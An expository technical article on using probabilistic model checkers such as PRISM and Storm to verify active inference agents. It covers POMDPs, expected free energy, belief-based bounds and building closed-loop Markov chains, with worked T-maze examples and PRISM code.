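# Probabilistic model checking of active inference agents

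## Active inference agents and probabilistic model checkers

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience and that engineers now also use to build artificial agents. Such an agent has a probabilistic model of its environment. It uses Bayesian inference to update its beliefs about the environment's current state from new observations, and it chooses actions by scoring their expected consequences. Probabilistic model checking is a technique from computer science in which a program, the model checker, takes a mathematical model of a system that behaves partly at random and a precise requirement, such as "the robot reaches its charger within ten steps with probability at least 0.9", and computes whether the model meets it.

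A probabilistic model checker would calculate how likely an active inference agent is to behave in a given way across every possible run, including the rare ones in which accidents tend to happen. A thousand simulations show only what the agent did in those runs. Researchers in the two fields write their models in almost the same mathematical language, so using a checker on such an agent is a fairly obvious idea, but nobody seems to have published an attempt.

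### The model inside the agent

Active inference and probabilistic model checking both use the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which describes a world that changes in discrete steps and that the decision-maker observes only indirectly. A POMDP has a finite set of hidden states $s$, a finite set of actions $u$ and a finite set of observations $o$. It also specifies the probability of starting in each state, $P(s_1)$, of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $u$ in state $s$, $P(s' \mid s, u)$, and of receiving observation $o$ in state $s$, $P(o \mid s)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many definitions add a reward for each state or action. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) omits the reward because active inference specifies an agent's targets in another way.

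*pymdp* (Heins, Millidge and colleagues, 2022) describes an open-source Python library for building active inference agents. The library stores an agent's whole generative model (its own probabilistic model of hidden states, observations and the effects of actions) in a few arrays of numbers. pymdp's *T-Maze Demo* fills in these arrays for a simulated rat that starts in the centre of a T-shaped maze. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock. The rat does not know which is which, but a cue at the foot of the maze points to the cheese. With five locations and two possible places for the cheese, the model has ten hidden states.

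| Array | What it holds | Its content in the T-maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | the probability of each observation in each hidden state | the rat sees its location exactly; the arms and the cue are fully reliable |
| B | the probability of each next state, for each state and action | the rat can stay or move to an adjacent cell; the cheese never moves |
| C | preferences over observations | cheese +2, shock −3, everything else 0 |
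| D | the belief before the first observation | certainly in the centre; cheese left or right with equal probability |
| E | a prior weight on each candidate course of action, or "habit" | left out |

The numbers in C are relative log probabilities, so only the differences between them matter. Exponentiating and normalising the demo's values gives about 88% for cheese, 12% for no outcome and 0.6% for a shock. C thus expresses a goal as a forecast, but it does not limit how often the shock actually happens. That frequency depends on the maze and the rest of the agent, and is the sort of number a model checker computes.

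The generative model can also be wrong. In the demo's opening example, the programmer copies A and B from the simulated maze, so the rat knows exactly how its world works, but the model and the world need not match. Heins and colleagues point out that the world outside the agent need not even be a POMDP, as long as it accepts the agent's actions and returns observations that the agent's model can represent. Verifying the agent therefore requires a second model, the environment model, which describes the world in which the agent will act and may differ from what the agent assumes.

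### From observation to belief

A belief is the agent's probability distribution over hidden states, given everything it has observed and done. Suppose the agent holds belief $b$, takes action $u$ and then observes $o$. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, u)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} P(o \mid s'') \sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s, u)\, b(s)}$$

The inner sum applies B to the old belief to predict the next state. The factor $P(o \mid s')$, one row of A, then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the result sum to one. Suppose the cue in the maze were correct only 80% of the time. A rat that starts at 50/50 and sees "left" then assigns 80% probability to left. If it stays and sees "left" again, that probability rises to 0.64/0.68, or about 94%. If the second cue points right instead, the probability returns to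 50%.

Active inference arrives at this update by way of a quantity called variational free energy. Let $Q(s)$ be any candidate belief. Its free energy is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big(\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o, s)\big) = D_{KL}\big(Q(s) \,\|\, P(s \mid o)\big) - \ln P(o)$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another and equals zero only when they coincide. The last term does not depend on $Q$. The belief with the lowest free energy is therefore the exact Bayesian answer, and an agent that can reach that minimum holds the same belief as one that never heard of free energy.

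The two differ when the agent restricts $Q$ to save computation. By default, pymdp keeps a separate belief for each factor of the hidden state (location and cheese position, in the maze), multiplies them together, and adjusts them in turn for up to ten rounds. In the T-maze the product is exact, because the rat always knows where it is. In other models it can be quite inaccurate. If an observation reveals only that two coins show the same face, the exact belief puts half its weight on "both heads" and half on "both tails", and no product of two separate beliefs can express that. A verifier has to use the belief the agent computes, even when it is approximate.

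### Scoring courses of action

In active inference, a "policy" is a candidate sequence of future actions, such as "go to the cue, then stay", whereas in the POMDP literature it is a rule that maps the whole history of observations and actions to the next action. Below, "policy" has its active inference sense, and "controller" means the history-to-action rule. The T-maze agent plans two steps ahead with five possible moves at each step, so it has 25 policies. The number of policies grows exponentially with the length of the sequences.

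For each policy the agent carries its present belief forward through B to get the states it expects, and through A to get the observations it expects. It then computes the policy's expected free energy $G$, where lower is better. The version in pymdp adds up, over the future steps $\tau$ of the policy $\pi$,

$$G_\tau(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}\, D_{KL}\big(Q(s \mid o, \pi) \,\|\, Q(s \mid \pi)\big)}_{\text{information gain}} \; - \; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)} \ln \tilde{P}(o)}_{\text{expected preference}}$$

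where $\tilde{P}(o)$ is the distribution encoded in C. Information gain is the average distance by which the coming observation would move the belief. Expected preference is the average log preference of what the agent will see.

The T-maze demo illustrates how information gain and preference trade off. The scores here are calculated from the demo's arrays for a single step, leaving out a constant that all options share, and lower scores are better. Waiting in the centre reveals nothing and has preference 0, so it scores 0. Checking the reliable cue reveals which of two equally likely arms holds the cheese, a gain of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so it scores −0.69. Visiting an arm blind provides the same information, because finding cheese or shock gives the answer away, but its expected preference is half of +2 plus half of −3, or −0.5, so it scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The cue has the best score,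 but the blind visit still beats waiting, even though the rat dislikes the shock more than it likes the cheese, because the information gain outweighs the negative expected preference. Lowering the shock's entry from −3 to −3.4 would make waiting better than the blind visit, which is hard to see by looking at C.

Standard pymdp also evaluates each future step in the sum from the present belief carried forward, without accounting for what the agent would have learned on the way. A policy that visits a perfect cue and stays there is therefore credited with an information gain of $\ln 2$ twice, though the second observation can reveal nothing new. In a variant called sophisticated inference, the agent also considers what it will believe later, which requires searching a growing tree of possibilities.

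Many papers write expected free energy as risk plus ambiguity instead. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, give a definition that, for an agent whose arrays stay fixed, comes to

$$G_\tau(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big(Q(s \mid \pi) \,\|\, \hat{P}(s)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\, H\big(P(o \mid s)\big)}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

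Here $\hat{P}(s)$ is a distribution over preferred *states*, and $H$ is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the observation is once the state is known. Risk is how far the distribution of states expected under the policy is from the preferred distribution. If the agent learns its arrays, the formula has another term for what it would learn about them.

The two formulas agree if the preferences are about observations, but not if they are about states. Information gain equals the entropy of the expected observations minus the ambiguity, so when risk is measured over observations, as $D_{KL}(Q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, \tilde{P}(o))$, the terms rearrange exactly into the pymdp formula. De Vries and colleagues call the observation and state versions distinct cost functions. The state version is at least as high whenever the preferred observations are the ones that the preferred states would produce.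 The gap can vary between policies, so the two versions can rank policies differently. A verifier therefore needs to know which formula the code contains, because "the agent minimises expected free energy" does not specify it.

### Choosing, and how firmly

Scores become choices through the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them:

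$$Q(\pi) = \frac{\exp\big(-\gamma\, G(\pi) + \ln E(\pi)\big)}{\sum_{\pi'} \exp\big(-\gamma\, G(\pi') + \ln E(\pi')\big)}$$

The number $\gamma$ is the precision. *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (2020) describes it as governing how goal-directed and how random the agent is. At $\gamma = 0$ the scores drop out and only the habits in E remain. At high $\gamma$ nearly all the probability goes to the best score. The default in pymdp is 16. (A fuller version in the same library also subtracts the variational free energy of each policy, which reflects how well that policy fits the observations so far.)

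If the three options scored above (the cue, one blind arm, waiting) were the only policies and the agent had no habits, their probabilities at $\gamma = 1$ would be about 47%, 29% and 24%. At $\gamma = 16$, the cue would get 99.96%, the blind arm about 0.03% and waiting about 0.002%. A softmax over finite scores never gives a policy zero probability unless its habit weight is zero. An agent that samples its policy this way can therefore rarely meet a requirement of the form "never does X" for an action open to it, but it can meet one such as "does X with probability at most 0.001".

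pymdp then sums the probabilities of all policies that share a first action and, by default, takes the action with the highest total. Several middling policies that start with the same action can together have a higher probability than the single best policy, so precision matters even when the action isn't sampled. pymdp can instead sample the action, using a second softmax with its own parameter, alpha, which also defaults to 16.

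After each action, the agent observes, updates its belief and scores all the policies again. From the outside, this loop is a controller that maps a history of observations and actions to an action or a distribution over actions. The candidate policies are internal to the controller.

### What a probabilistic model checker computes

The simplest model a checker accepts is a discrete-time Markov chain, which has a set of states and, for each state, one probability distribution over the next state. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions. Several actions may be available in a state, each with its own distribution over next states, and the model does not specify which one is chosen. Once a controller is fixed to make these choices, the behaviour is purely probabilistic. States carry labels, which are yes-or-no statements such as "goal" or "hazard", and the user builds requirements from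 them.

A POMDP, in these terms, is an MDP whose controller may use only the observations. In *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) use the game Mastermind to explain why this restriction is needed. A player who can see the secret code wins trivially, so an analysis that allows this is worthless. Their definition gives each state one fixed observation, whereas the A array gives each state a distribution over observations. They note that the general case reduces to the simpler one. One way to do this is to make each combination of hidden state and observation a separate state.

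Requirements come in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a run unfolds. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, set out the version that the PRISM model checker uses. Its P operator concerns the probability that a run satisfies some condition. The basic condition is "until": `a U b` holds on a run if `b` becomes true at some point and `a` is true at every step before that. "Eventually b", written `F b`, is the special case with no demand on the earlier steps. Adding a bound, as in `F<=10 b`, requires `b` within ten steps, whereas the unbounded form also counts runs that take a million. "Always b", written `G b`, means that `b` never fails. The R operator concerns expected totals, such as energy used or hazards entered, once the user has attached numbers to states or actions. Applied to a robot on a grid, following examples by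 Kwiatkowska and colleagues:

| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| `P>=0.8 [ F<=10 "goal" ]` | the robot reaches its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8 |
| `Pmax=? [ !"hazard" U "goal" ]` | the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal without entering the hazard first |
| `R{"hazard"}<=1.5 [ C<=20 ]` | over the first 20 steps, the expected number of hazard entries is at most 1.5 |
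| `R{"steps"}min=? [ F "goal" ]` | the lowest achievable expected number of steps to the goal |

On an MDP, a formula with a threshold holds only if it holds under every controller. For a formula with "max" or "min", the checker computes the highest or lowest value any controller can produce, and it can also return a controller that attains that value. A Markov chain has no choices for a controller to make, so `P=?` returns a single number.

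A three-state chain, invented here for illustration, shows where such a number comes from. A robot is searching. At each step it goes on searching with probability 0.5, finds its goal with probability 0.4, or falls into a hazard with probability 0.1. The goal and the hazard are both final. In PRISM's language:

```
dtmc
module robot
  s : [0..2] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=0) + 0.4:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
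  [] s>0 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
label "goal"   = (s=1);
label "hazard" = (s=2);
```

Let $x$ be the probability of ever reaching the goal from the searching state. After one step the robot is at the goal (0.4), in the hazard, from which it never arrives (0.1), or where it began (0.5), so

$$x = 0.4 + 0.1 \cdot 0 + 0.5\,x, \qquad x = 0.8$$

That is the answer to `P=? [ F "goal" ]`. With a step bound $k$, the answer is $0.8\,(1 - 0.5^k)$, which gives 0.4 for one step, 0.6 for two and 0.7 for three. The search takes an expected 2 steps to end, whether or not it reaches the goal. The expected number of steps to the goal is infinite because a fifth of all runs never reach it. Checkers detect such cases by analysing the model's graph before they do any numerical computation.

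Real models have one such equation per state, and there may be millions of states. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that tools mostly use value iteration, which starts from a rough guess and applies the equations repeatedly. On the small chain it yields 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and so on, always below the true value of 0.8. Stopping early therefore gives the wrong verdict on whether the probability is *at least* 0.8. Some versions of value iteration have sound error bounds, and Storm, the other widely used checker, can calculate with exact fractions. The difference matters when a probability is very close to the threshold in the requirement.

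According to Hensel and colleagues, a model checker returns one of three results: the property holds, the model violates it, or the checker ran out of time or memory. A user can also ask for the numerical value instead of a verdict. If the checker is implemented correctly, its verdicts are guaranteed, but only for the model. If the real hazard has probability 0.2, the answer of 0.8 is correct for the model but not for the real robot.

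### How far anyone has tried the combination

Active inference agents are attractive targets for model checking because their model of the world is explicit. The T-maze agent's model is discrete and readable, with ten hidden states and a few small tables, whereas a neural network trained to output actions has only weights for a verifier to examine. *Verification and External Parameter Inference* (2025) lists POMDPs among the models that probabilistic model checking supports, and names PRISM and Storm as the tools that made the technique easier to adopt. Storm reads PRISM's language and has a Python interface, which is convenient when the agent is a Python program.

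Although active inference and PRISM share the POMDP formalism, typing A and B into PRISM gives a POMDP with no agent in it. Verification would then cover every controller that could act in that world, including controllers that no active inference agent would follow. This problem is undecidable in general when there is no step bound. The model omits the expected free energy, the precision and the habits, which determine what this particular agent does.

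Searches of arXiv and the web up to October 2026 found no published run of PRISM, Storm or a similar tool on an active inference agent. No talk or poster title in the 2025 programme of the International Workshop on Active Inference, *IWAI 2025* (2025), mentions model checking, verification or temporal logic. The 2024 workshop had 17 full papers and 33 posters, according to Buckley, Cialfi and colleagues (2025) in *Preface*, and none of the proceedings' topical sections, as listed on Schweitzer Online's page for *Active Inference*, concerns verification. These searches could easily have missed an unpublished attempt or one with an unexpected title. The closest work within the field is Smithe's *Structured Active Inference* (2024), which suggests giving policies types, as programming languages do, to make them amenable to formal verification.

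Closer precedents exist outside the field. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a translator that turns an agent program into a complete PRISM model in tens of milliseconds, with one variable for every belief and one for every plan. The checker can then compute, for instance, the maximum probability that the agent ever executes "go left" and "go right" at the same time. But the beliefs in that architecture are items such as percepts and mental notes, which each fit easily in one PRISM variable, unlike a probability distribution over ten states.

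Gross and Spieker come even closer. They take a controller trained by reinforcement learning that chooses its actions at random, combine it with an MDP and a temporal-logic formula, and check the resulting model in Storm. Their method works with any learning algorithm as long as the algorithm and its environment together satisfy the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. An active inference agent does not satisfy this property if "state" means only the state of the maze. Two rats at the same junction, with the cheese in the same arm, will turn different ways if one has seen the cue and the other has not. They turn different ways because their beliefs differ, so the state used in model checking has to include the agent's belief.

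## Deciding what to verify: every possible controller, or this agent

A POMDP does not include the agent, so PRISM and Storm analyse it by searching for the highest or lowest value that any observation-based controller can produce. A safety case for an active inference agent instead needs the probability under the controller that will run. The two values can differ greatly, and computing them requires very different methods.

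### A small world with both answers

A simplified T-maze, invented for this example, shows the difference. The rat starts beside a cue that is right 80% of the time. It can look at the cue again as often as it likes, or run to an arm, where it gets cheese or a shock and the trial ends.

To give each state the one fixed observation that the tools expect, the user makes each pair of hidden state and observation, $(s, o)$, a state labelled with $o$. The transition probabilities become

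$$P\big((s', o') \mid (s, o), u\big) = P(s' \mid s, u)\, P(o' \mid s')$$

so the noise moves out of the observation and into the transition. Norman, Parker and Zou, in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*, note that the rewritten model is only polynomially larger. They also assume a single, recognisable initial state, so the rat's initial uncertainty goes into an extra first step:

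```
pomdp
observables loc, sees endobservables
module maze
  loc    : [0..2] init 0;  // before the start, at the cue, in an arm
  cheese : [0..1] init 0;  // hidden: left, right
  sees   : [0..4] init 0;  // nothing, "left", "right", cheese, shock
  [start] loc=0 -> 0.4:(loc'=1)&(cheese'=0)&(sees'=1)
                 + 0.1:(loc'=1)&(cheese'=0)&(sees'=2)
                 + 0.1:(loc'=1)&(cheese'=1)&(sees'=1)
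                 + 0.4:(loc'=1)&(cheese'=1)&(sees'=2);
  [look]  loc=1 & cheese=0 -> 0.8:(sees'=1) + 0.2:(sees'=2);
  [look]  loc=1 & cheese=1 -> 0.2:(sees'=1) + 0.8:(sees'=2);
  [left]  loc=1 & cheese=0 -> (loc'=2)&(sees'=3);
  [left]  loc=1 & cheese=1 -> (loc'=2)&(sees'=4);
  [right] loc=1 & cheese=0 -> (loc'=2)&(sees'=4);
  [right] loc=1 & cheese=1 -> (loc'=2)&(sees'=3);
  [stay]  loc=2 -> true;
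endmodule
```

The `observables` line lists what a controller may use, and it omits `cheese`. The action names matter because a controller must treat two states alike if they have the same history of observations and actions, so "go left" has to mean the same thing in both.

Depending on the controller, the probability of a shock ranges from 0 up to, but not including, 1. It is 0 for a rat that keeps looking forever, and close to 1 for a rat that looks many times and then runs to the *wrong* arm. This range is the checker's correct answer for controllers in general, but it is too wide to be useful.

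Now fix one controller: look until one side leads by two readings, then run to that side. It needs three memory states, for a lead of −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the cheese is on the left, and let $x_m$ be the probability of ending at the cheese when "left" leads by $m$. Then

$$x_0 = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_{-1}, \qquad x_1 = 0.8 + 0.2\,x_0, \qquad x_{-1} = 0.8\,x_0$$

which gives $x_0 = 16/17$, or about 94%. The other side is symmetrical, so this rat gets a shock in about 6% of runs.

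The same calculation works for any finite-state controller, meaning one with finitely many memory states. If the world has $n$ states and the controller has $m$, there are at most $nm$ pairs of world state and memory state. The controller settles every choice of action, so the result is a finite Markov chain, which can be checked without a step bound by solving one linear equation per pair. Kwiatkowska and colleagues state that, for formulas that combine simple labels, the complexity of checking an MDP is polynomial in its size. This also covers the Markov chain, which is an MDP with one action per state.

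An active inference agent is a finite-state controller if its beliefs and anything else it remembers can form only finitely many combinations. The next section builds the agent's Markov chain. If there are too many beliefs, a verifier can sometimes learn a finite-state controller from the planner instead, as discussed later.

### Why the question about every controller can be undecidable

In a fully observable MDP, the best controller for reaching a target needs no memory, and there are only finitely many memoryless deterministic controllers to compare. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) points out that the best controller in a POMDP may need the full history. A useful history can be arbitrarily long.

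With a step bound, the problem is still finite, because only finitely many histories are possible within $k$ steps and each allows finitely many actions. A program can in principle try every combination, but that can take very long. Five actions and four observations allow up to $20^{10}$ histories of ten steps, about ten trillion, although many lead to the same belief.

Without a step bound, a program can try larger and larger values of $k$. In the small maze, the highest probability of reaching the cheese is 0.8 within two steps, 0.896 within four and 0.942 within six. It exceeds 0.99 at fourteen steps, which disproves any claim that no controller can exceed that threshold. If the same claim is true for another POMDP, the probability never crosses the threshold, but checking any given $k$ doesn't rule out a larger $k$ that would cross it. A mathematician can prove the claim for some models,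 but Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle it for every POMDP.

Planning researchers often avoid the difficulty by discounting, which multiplies the value of an event by a factor such as 0.95 for each step of delay. At that rate, a crash at step 100 has about 0.6% of its undiscounted weight. Bork and colleagues object that discounting underestimates the probability of reaching a bad state after many steps and is therefore inadequate for some safety analyses.

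### Treating beliefs as states

The tools get around undecidability by computing bounds. They start from the belief MDP, a fully observable decision process whose states are the beliefs themselves. Taking action $u$ in belief $b$ leads, with the probability of each observation $o$, to the updated belief $b^{u,o}$. Let $V(b)$ be the highest achievable probability of reaching the target from $b$. It equals 1 when $b$ is certain that the target has been reached, 0 when the target is out of reach, and otherwise

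$$V(b) = \max_u \sum_o P(o \mid b, u)\, V(b^{u,o})$$

The value at the initial belief equals the highest probability over all observation-based controllers of the POMDP. But the number of beliefs can be infinite. The original T-maze, with a perfectly reliable cue, has at most 15, because there are five locations and the cheese is either known to be on the left, known to be on the right, or unknown. With an 80% cue, every extra reading in favour of one side gives a new belief (80%, 94%, 98.5% and so on).

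Both tools rely on $V$ being convex, meaning that its value at a mixture of beliefs is never higher than the same mixture of its values at those beliefs. This holds because extra information cannot make the best controller do worse. For example, an 80% belief in "left" is a mixture of certainty (weight 0.6) and a 50% belief (weight 0.4), since $0.6 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 0.5 = 0.8$. Replacing the 80% belief with a lottery between those two gives the controller extra information, so the result may overestimate what the best controller achieves but never underestimate it.

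In the small maze with at most two readings, the true maximum probability of getting the cheese is 0.8. If the only available beliefs are 0%, 50% and 100%, the free hints raise the computed probability to $0.6 + 0.4 \cdot 0.8 = 0.92$. Adding the beliefs 20% and 80% lowers it to exactly 0.8.

### How PRISM finds its bounds

The method that Norman and colleagues built into PRISM, published in 2017, has four steps. For a highest probability they are:

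1. PRISM rewrites the requirement as a question about reaching a target.
2. It lays a grid over the beliefs, using only probabilities that are multiples of $1/M$, where $M$ is the resolution. It runs value iteration on the grid points and interpolates wherever an update lands between them. By convexity, this gives an upper bound.
3. It steps through the real beliefs, choosing at each one an action that looks best according to those values. This produces a finite-memory controller. PRISM builds and solves that controller's Markov chain, and the result is a lower bound, because the best controller is at least as good as this one.
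4. If the requirement's threshold falls between the two bounds, it increases $M$ and repeats steps 2 and 3.

Step 3 is the single-controller calculation again. PRISM's POMDP method thus already checks fixed controllers, though only ones it has made itself.

One of the paper's examples is a robot in a maze of 11 cells that can detect only the walls around it. The robot needs 4.3 moves on average to reach its target, compared with 3.9 if it could see where it was. PRISM computes the 4.3 exactly with a grid of 19 points. Because the aim is to find the *lowest* expected number of moves, the grid now gives the lower bound and the controller from step 3 gives the upper one. For a slightly larger maze, with 14 states, the bounds are 4.38 and infinity at $M = 2$, because the controller sometimes never reaches the target. They are 4.87 and 5.31 at $M = 3$, and meet at 5.31 at $M = 6$, with 501 points.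 Norman and colleagues cannot estimate the error at a given resolution in advance, and a slightly finer grid can even make the bounds worse, although they do eventually converge.

The size of the grid depends mostly on how many states share an observation. If $n$ states share one, the grid has $\binom{M+n-1}{M}$ points for that observation. At $M = 8$, a robot that could be in any of 8 identical cells needs 6,435 points, and one that could be in any of 15 needs 319,770. The paper's totals for these two cases are each one point higher, and the running times were 1 second and 61 seconds. The total number of states in a POMDP is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. On a PC with 8 GB of memory, a network-scheduling model with 4,589 states, at most 4 of which shared an observation, took 893 seconds and gave upper and lower bounds that agreed to the precision shown. A privacy protocol with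 4,741 states, up to 36 of which shared an observation, took 1,044 seconds and gave bounds of 0.25 and 1.0.

### How Storm finds its bounds

Storm also replaces each belief with a probability distribution over nearby ones, which it takes from a finite set called the foundation. It starts from the initial belief and generates others as it reaches them, rather than constructing the whole grid in advance. The result is a finite MDP, which Storm can check by standard methods.

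Storm can also stop exploring at a belief and use an overestimate there. One that takes little compute comes from the fully observable MDP, where the controller observes the hidden state. It is the average of the highest probabilities from each hidden state, weighted by the belief. After each round, Storm adds beliefs to the foundation where the approximation was coarse, explores some of the beliefs where it had stopped, and reconnects beliefs to their new neighbours. This loop produces only upper bounds on the highest probability. For lower bounds, Storm runs a separate search through the real beliefs and stops after a certain number of them.

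Bork and colleagues compared the two tools with a limit of one hour and 32 GB of memory. In each of these examples the tools looked for a highest probability:

| Model | States | PRISM at resolution 4 | Best bounds from Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy protocol, 4 participants | 1,972 | 0.33 to 0.79 in 20 s | exactly 0.33 in 3.5 s |
| Privacy protocol, 6 participants | about 70,000 | out of memory | exactly 0.2 in 8.5 s |
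| Grid with unreliable movement | 17 | 0.21 to 1.0 in 2 s | 0.93 to 0.94, each within 60 s |
| Robot that must refuel, small | 208 | out of time | 0.67, within 60 s |
| Robot that must refuel, larger | 470 | out of memory | 0.45 to 0.58, then out of memory |

The privacy protocols have finitely many reachable beliefs (912 for four participants), so Storm could explore them all without approximation. The same is true of all the POMDPs that Bork and colleagues took from the PRISM paper. The 17-state grid is more worrying for active inference, because the field's demonstration models are about that size and the grid's upper bound of 0.94 required an approximation with roughly 300,000 states. These results are from 2020, and both tools may have improved since.

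### When a result about every controller is enough

If even the worst controller meets a requirement, so does every active inference agent in that environment. This guarantee holds for any preferences, precision or planning depth, so a designer can change them without repeating the check. It also holds if the agent's generative model is wrong or its beliefs are approximate, because even mistaken beliefs are computed from past observations and actions. It fails if the agent has a sensor or an action that the environment model leaves out.

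In the privacy protocol, for example, several cryptographers learn whether one of them paid for dinner without learning who. With four participants, the highest probability that one of them correctly guesses which of the others paid is 1/3, the same as for a blind guess. This limit holds for any strategy, so an active inference agent at the table could do no better.

The success probability of the *best* controller is also useful, because no agent can exceed it. In the small maze, no controller reaches the cheese within three steps with probability above 0.8. If the requirement is 0.9, no choice of preferences or precision will meet it, and the designer has to improve the cue or allow more time.

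It makes sense to check the fully observable MDP first, because that takes the least computation. The MDP allows more controllers than the POMDP, so if its worst case meets the requirement, the verifier can stop there. If it doesn't, the POMDP bounds might still meet it. But many requirements will fail both checks because some controller behaves absurdly, like the rat that deliberately runs to the shock. Verifying those requirements takes a model of the agent itself.

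### Why a reward cannot stand in for the agent

Since a checker can produce the best controller for a given reward, it is tempting to enter expected free energy as the reward and let the checker produce the agent. Walraven, Sijs and Burghouts (2025), in *Information gathering in POMDPs using active inference*, explain why standard POMDP algorithms cannot do this. Those algorithms take a reward that depends on the hidden state and the action, whereas expected free energy depends on the belief. In their notation, rearranged slightly, the score of a belief is

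$$G(b) = \sum_o P(o \mid b) \ln P(o \mid b) \; - \; \sum_o P(o \mid b) \ln \tilde{P}(o) \; + \; \sum_s b(s)\, H\big(P(o \mid s)\big)$$

The second and third terms are averages over hidden states, weighted by the belief, so a designer can get the same result by assigning a reward to each state. This doesn't work for the first term, which is not an average of this kind. With a reliable cue, looking gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information to a rat with a 50/50 belief about where the cheese is, and none to a rat that already knows. A state reward for looking would therefore have to be 0 whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and its average under the 50/50 belief would be 0 instead of 0.69.

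The bounds fail for the same reason. They require that interpolation never underestimate a value, but interpolating between the two certain beliefs gives 0 for the information available at a 50/50 belief.

Walraven and colleagues describe several ways around the restriction. One framework approximates a reward for certainty by a set of linear functions, with bounded error. Another, POMDP-IR, adds actions that let the agent guess the hidden state and earn an ordinary reward for being right. A checker could handle a POMDP-IR model, and the resulting controller would seek information, but it would follow a different score. Walraven and colleagues themselves use a tree-search planner, which can use belief-based rewards directly.

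They then argue that standard expected free energy does not capture uncertainty about the state, and add a term for it. That seems too strong, because the first and third terms together equal minus the expected information gain about the state. But the extra term does let a designer choose which hidden variable the agent should learn about and how much that should matter, which the standard version does not allow.

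If the belief MDP is finite, a user could bypass the restriction by writing it out as an ordinary MDP and assigning $-G(b)$ to each belief. The checker would then find the controller with the best total score, but this controller differs from the standard pymdp agent, which scores fixed action sequences and chooses among them with a softmax.

Two planners can also do equally well on a task and still behave differently. In one experiment by Walraven and colleagues, a robot had to find out whether a pipe was leaking and reach its destination before a deadline. It could choose between two thorough inspections that were equally informative about the leak, but one of them reported a leak by either of two signals at random. Over 100 simulated runs, the active inference planner and a reward-based planner both always arrived and always found out whether the pipe was leaking. The active inference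 planner always chose inspections with a predictable signal, as its ambiguity term would suggest, while the reward-based planner sometimes used the unpredictable one. The reward-based planner would therefore have violated a requirement never to use that inspection, which the active inference planner met in all 100 runs.

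## Turning the agent and its environment into one Markov chain

A verifier can pair an active inference agent with its world, as with the rat that looked until one side led by two readings. The agent's memory consists of the beliefs and other numbers that its code computes, whereas the rat's memory was a lead of −1, 0 or 1. The result is the closed-loop chain, in which the agent's actions change the world and observations of the world change the agent.

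The procedure and the crossing example in this section are illustrations, with figures worked out by hand, and not reported results.

### What the agent remembers

Each state of the chain must contain everything that can affect the agent's later choices. For a standard pymdp agent, this is only the belief and the last action, because the code that Heins and colleagues describe uses nothing else from the past to update the belief.

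Even the last action can be left out if the user records the agent just after it has updated its belief with a new observation. In the loop that *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes, the agent predicts the next state as soon as it acts and then corrects that prediction with the observation, so the corrected belief already reflects the action. A user who records the agent between the action and the observation has to store the action as well.

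Other agents remember more:

| Agent | What the chain must hold besides the true state |
|---|---|
| Standard pymdp, recorded just before it chooses | the belief |
| The same agent with preferences that change over time | the belief and a clock |
| pymdp with marginal message passing | recent observations and actions, and the belief at the start of that window |
| An agent that has to infer its own actions | a belief for each policy and the posterior over policies, or all observations so far |

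Marginal message passing is a more elaborate inference method that re-estimates several past states together. Heins and colleagues say that pymdp needs it to reproduce the behaviour of agents from SPM, the older MATLAB software used for many active inference simulations. A chain that kept only the latest belief would not correctly model an agent that uses this method.

Action-unaware agents, which have to infer their own actions, need the most care. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* compares them with agents that know what they did. An action-unaware agent's policy is a complete sequence of actions for an episode, and the agent has to infer which sequence it has been following. It keeps separate beliefs about past, present and future states for every policy, and lowers the probability of policies that explain the observations badly. In the paper's small T-maze, with three moves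 per episode, it keeps beliefs for up to 64 policies.

Storing the observations so far is usually simpler, because an agent with fixed arrays computes everything else from them. The real action must affect only the world, so the belief update must not receive it. If a user passes it to the update, as the standard pymdp loop does, the chain describes a better-informed agent. This mistake would be hard to detect from success rates, because in the paper's T-maze experiment ten agents of each kind learned to reach the goal at almost the same speed.

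### Building the chain

Let $s$ be the true state in the environment model and $m$ the agent's memory. Let $\sigma(u \mid m)$ be the probability that an agent with memory $m$ takes action $u$, and let $f(m, u, o)$ be its memory after it has taken $u$ and observed $o$. A program can then build the chain as follows:

1. For every possible first state and first observation, run the agent's update and store the pair $(s, m)$ with its probability.
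2. Pick a stored pair that has not been expanded yet, and compute the probability of every action from the agent's scores.
3. For each action, use the environment model to list the possible next states and, for each of those, the possible observations, with their probabilities.
4. For each observation, run the agent's update to get its new memory.
5. If the new pair is already in the store, add the new transition to it. If not, store it as a new state. Return to step 2 until every pair has been expanded.
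6. Attach labels. They can concern the true state, the agent's memory or both, so "the path is hazardous and the agent believes it is clear" is a legitimate label.
7. Export the states, transitions and labels to the checker.

In one formula, the transition probabilities are

$$P\big((s', m') \mid (s, m)\big) = \sum_u \sigma(u \mid m)\, P_{\text{env}}(s' \mid s, u) \sum_{o \,:\, f(m,u,o) = m'} P_{\text{env}}(o \mid s')$$

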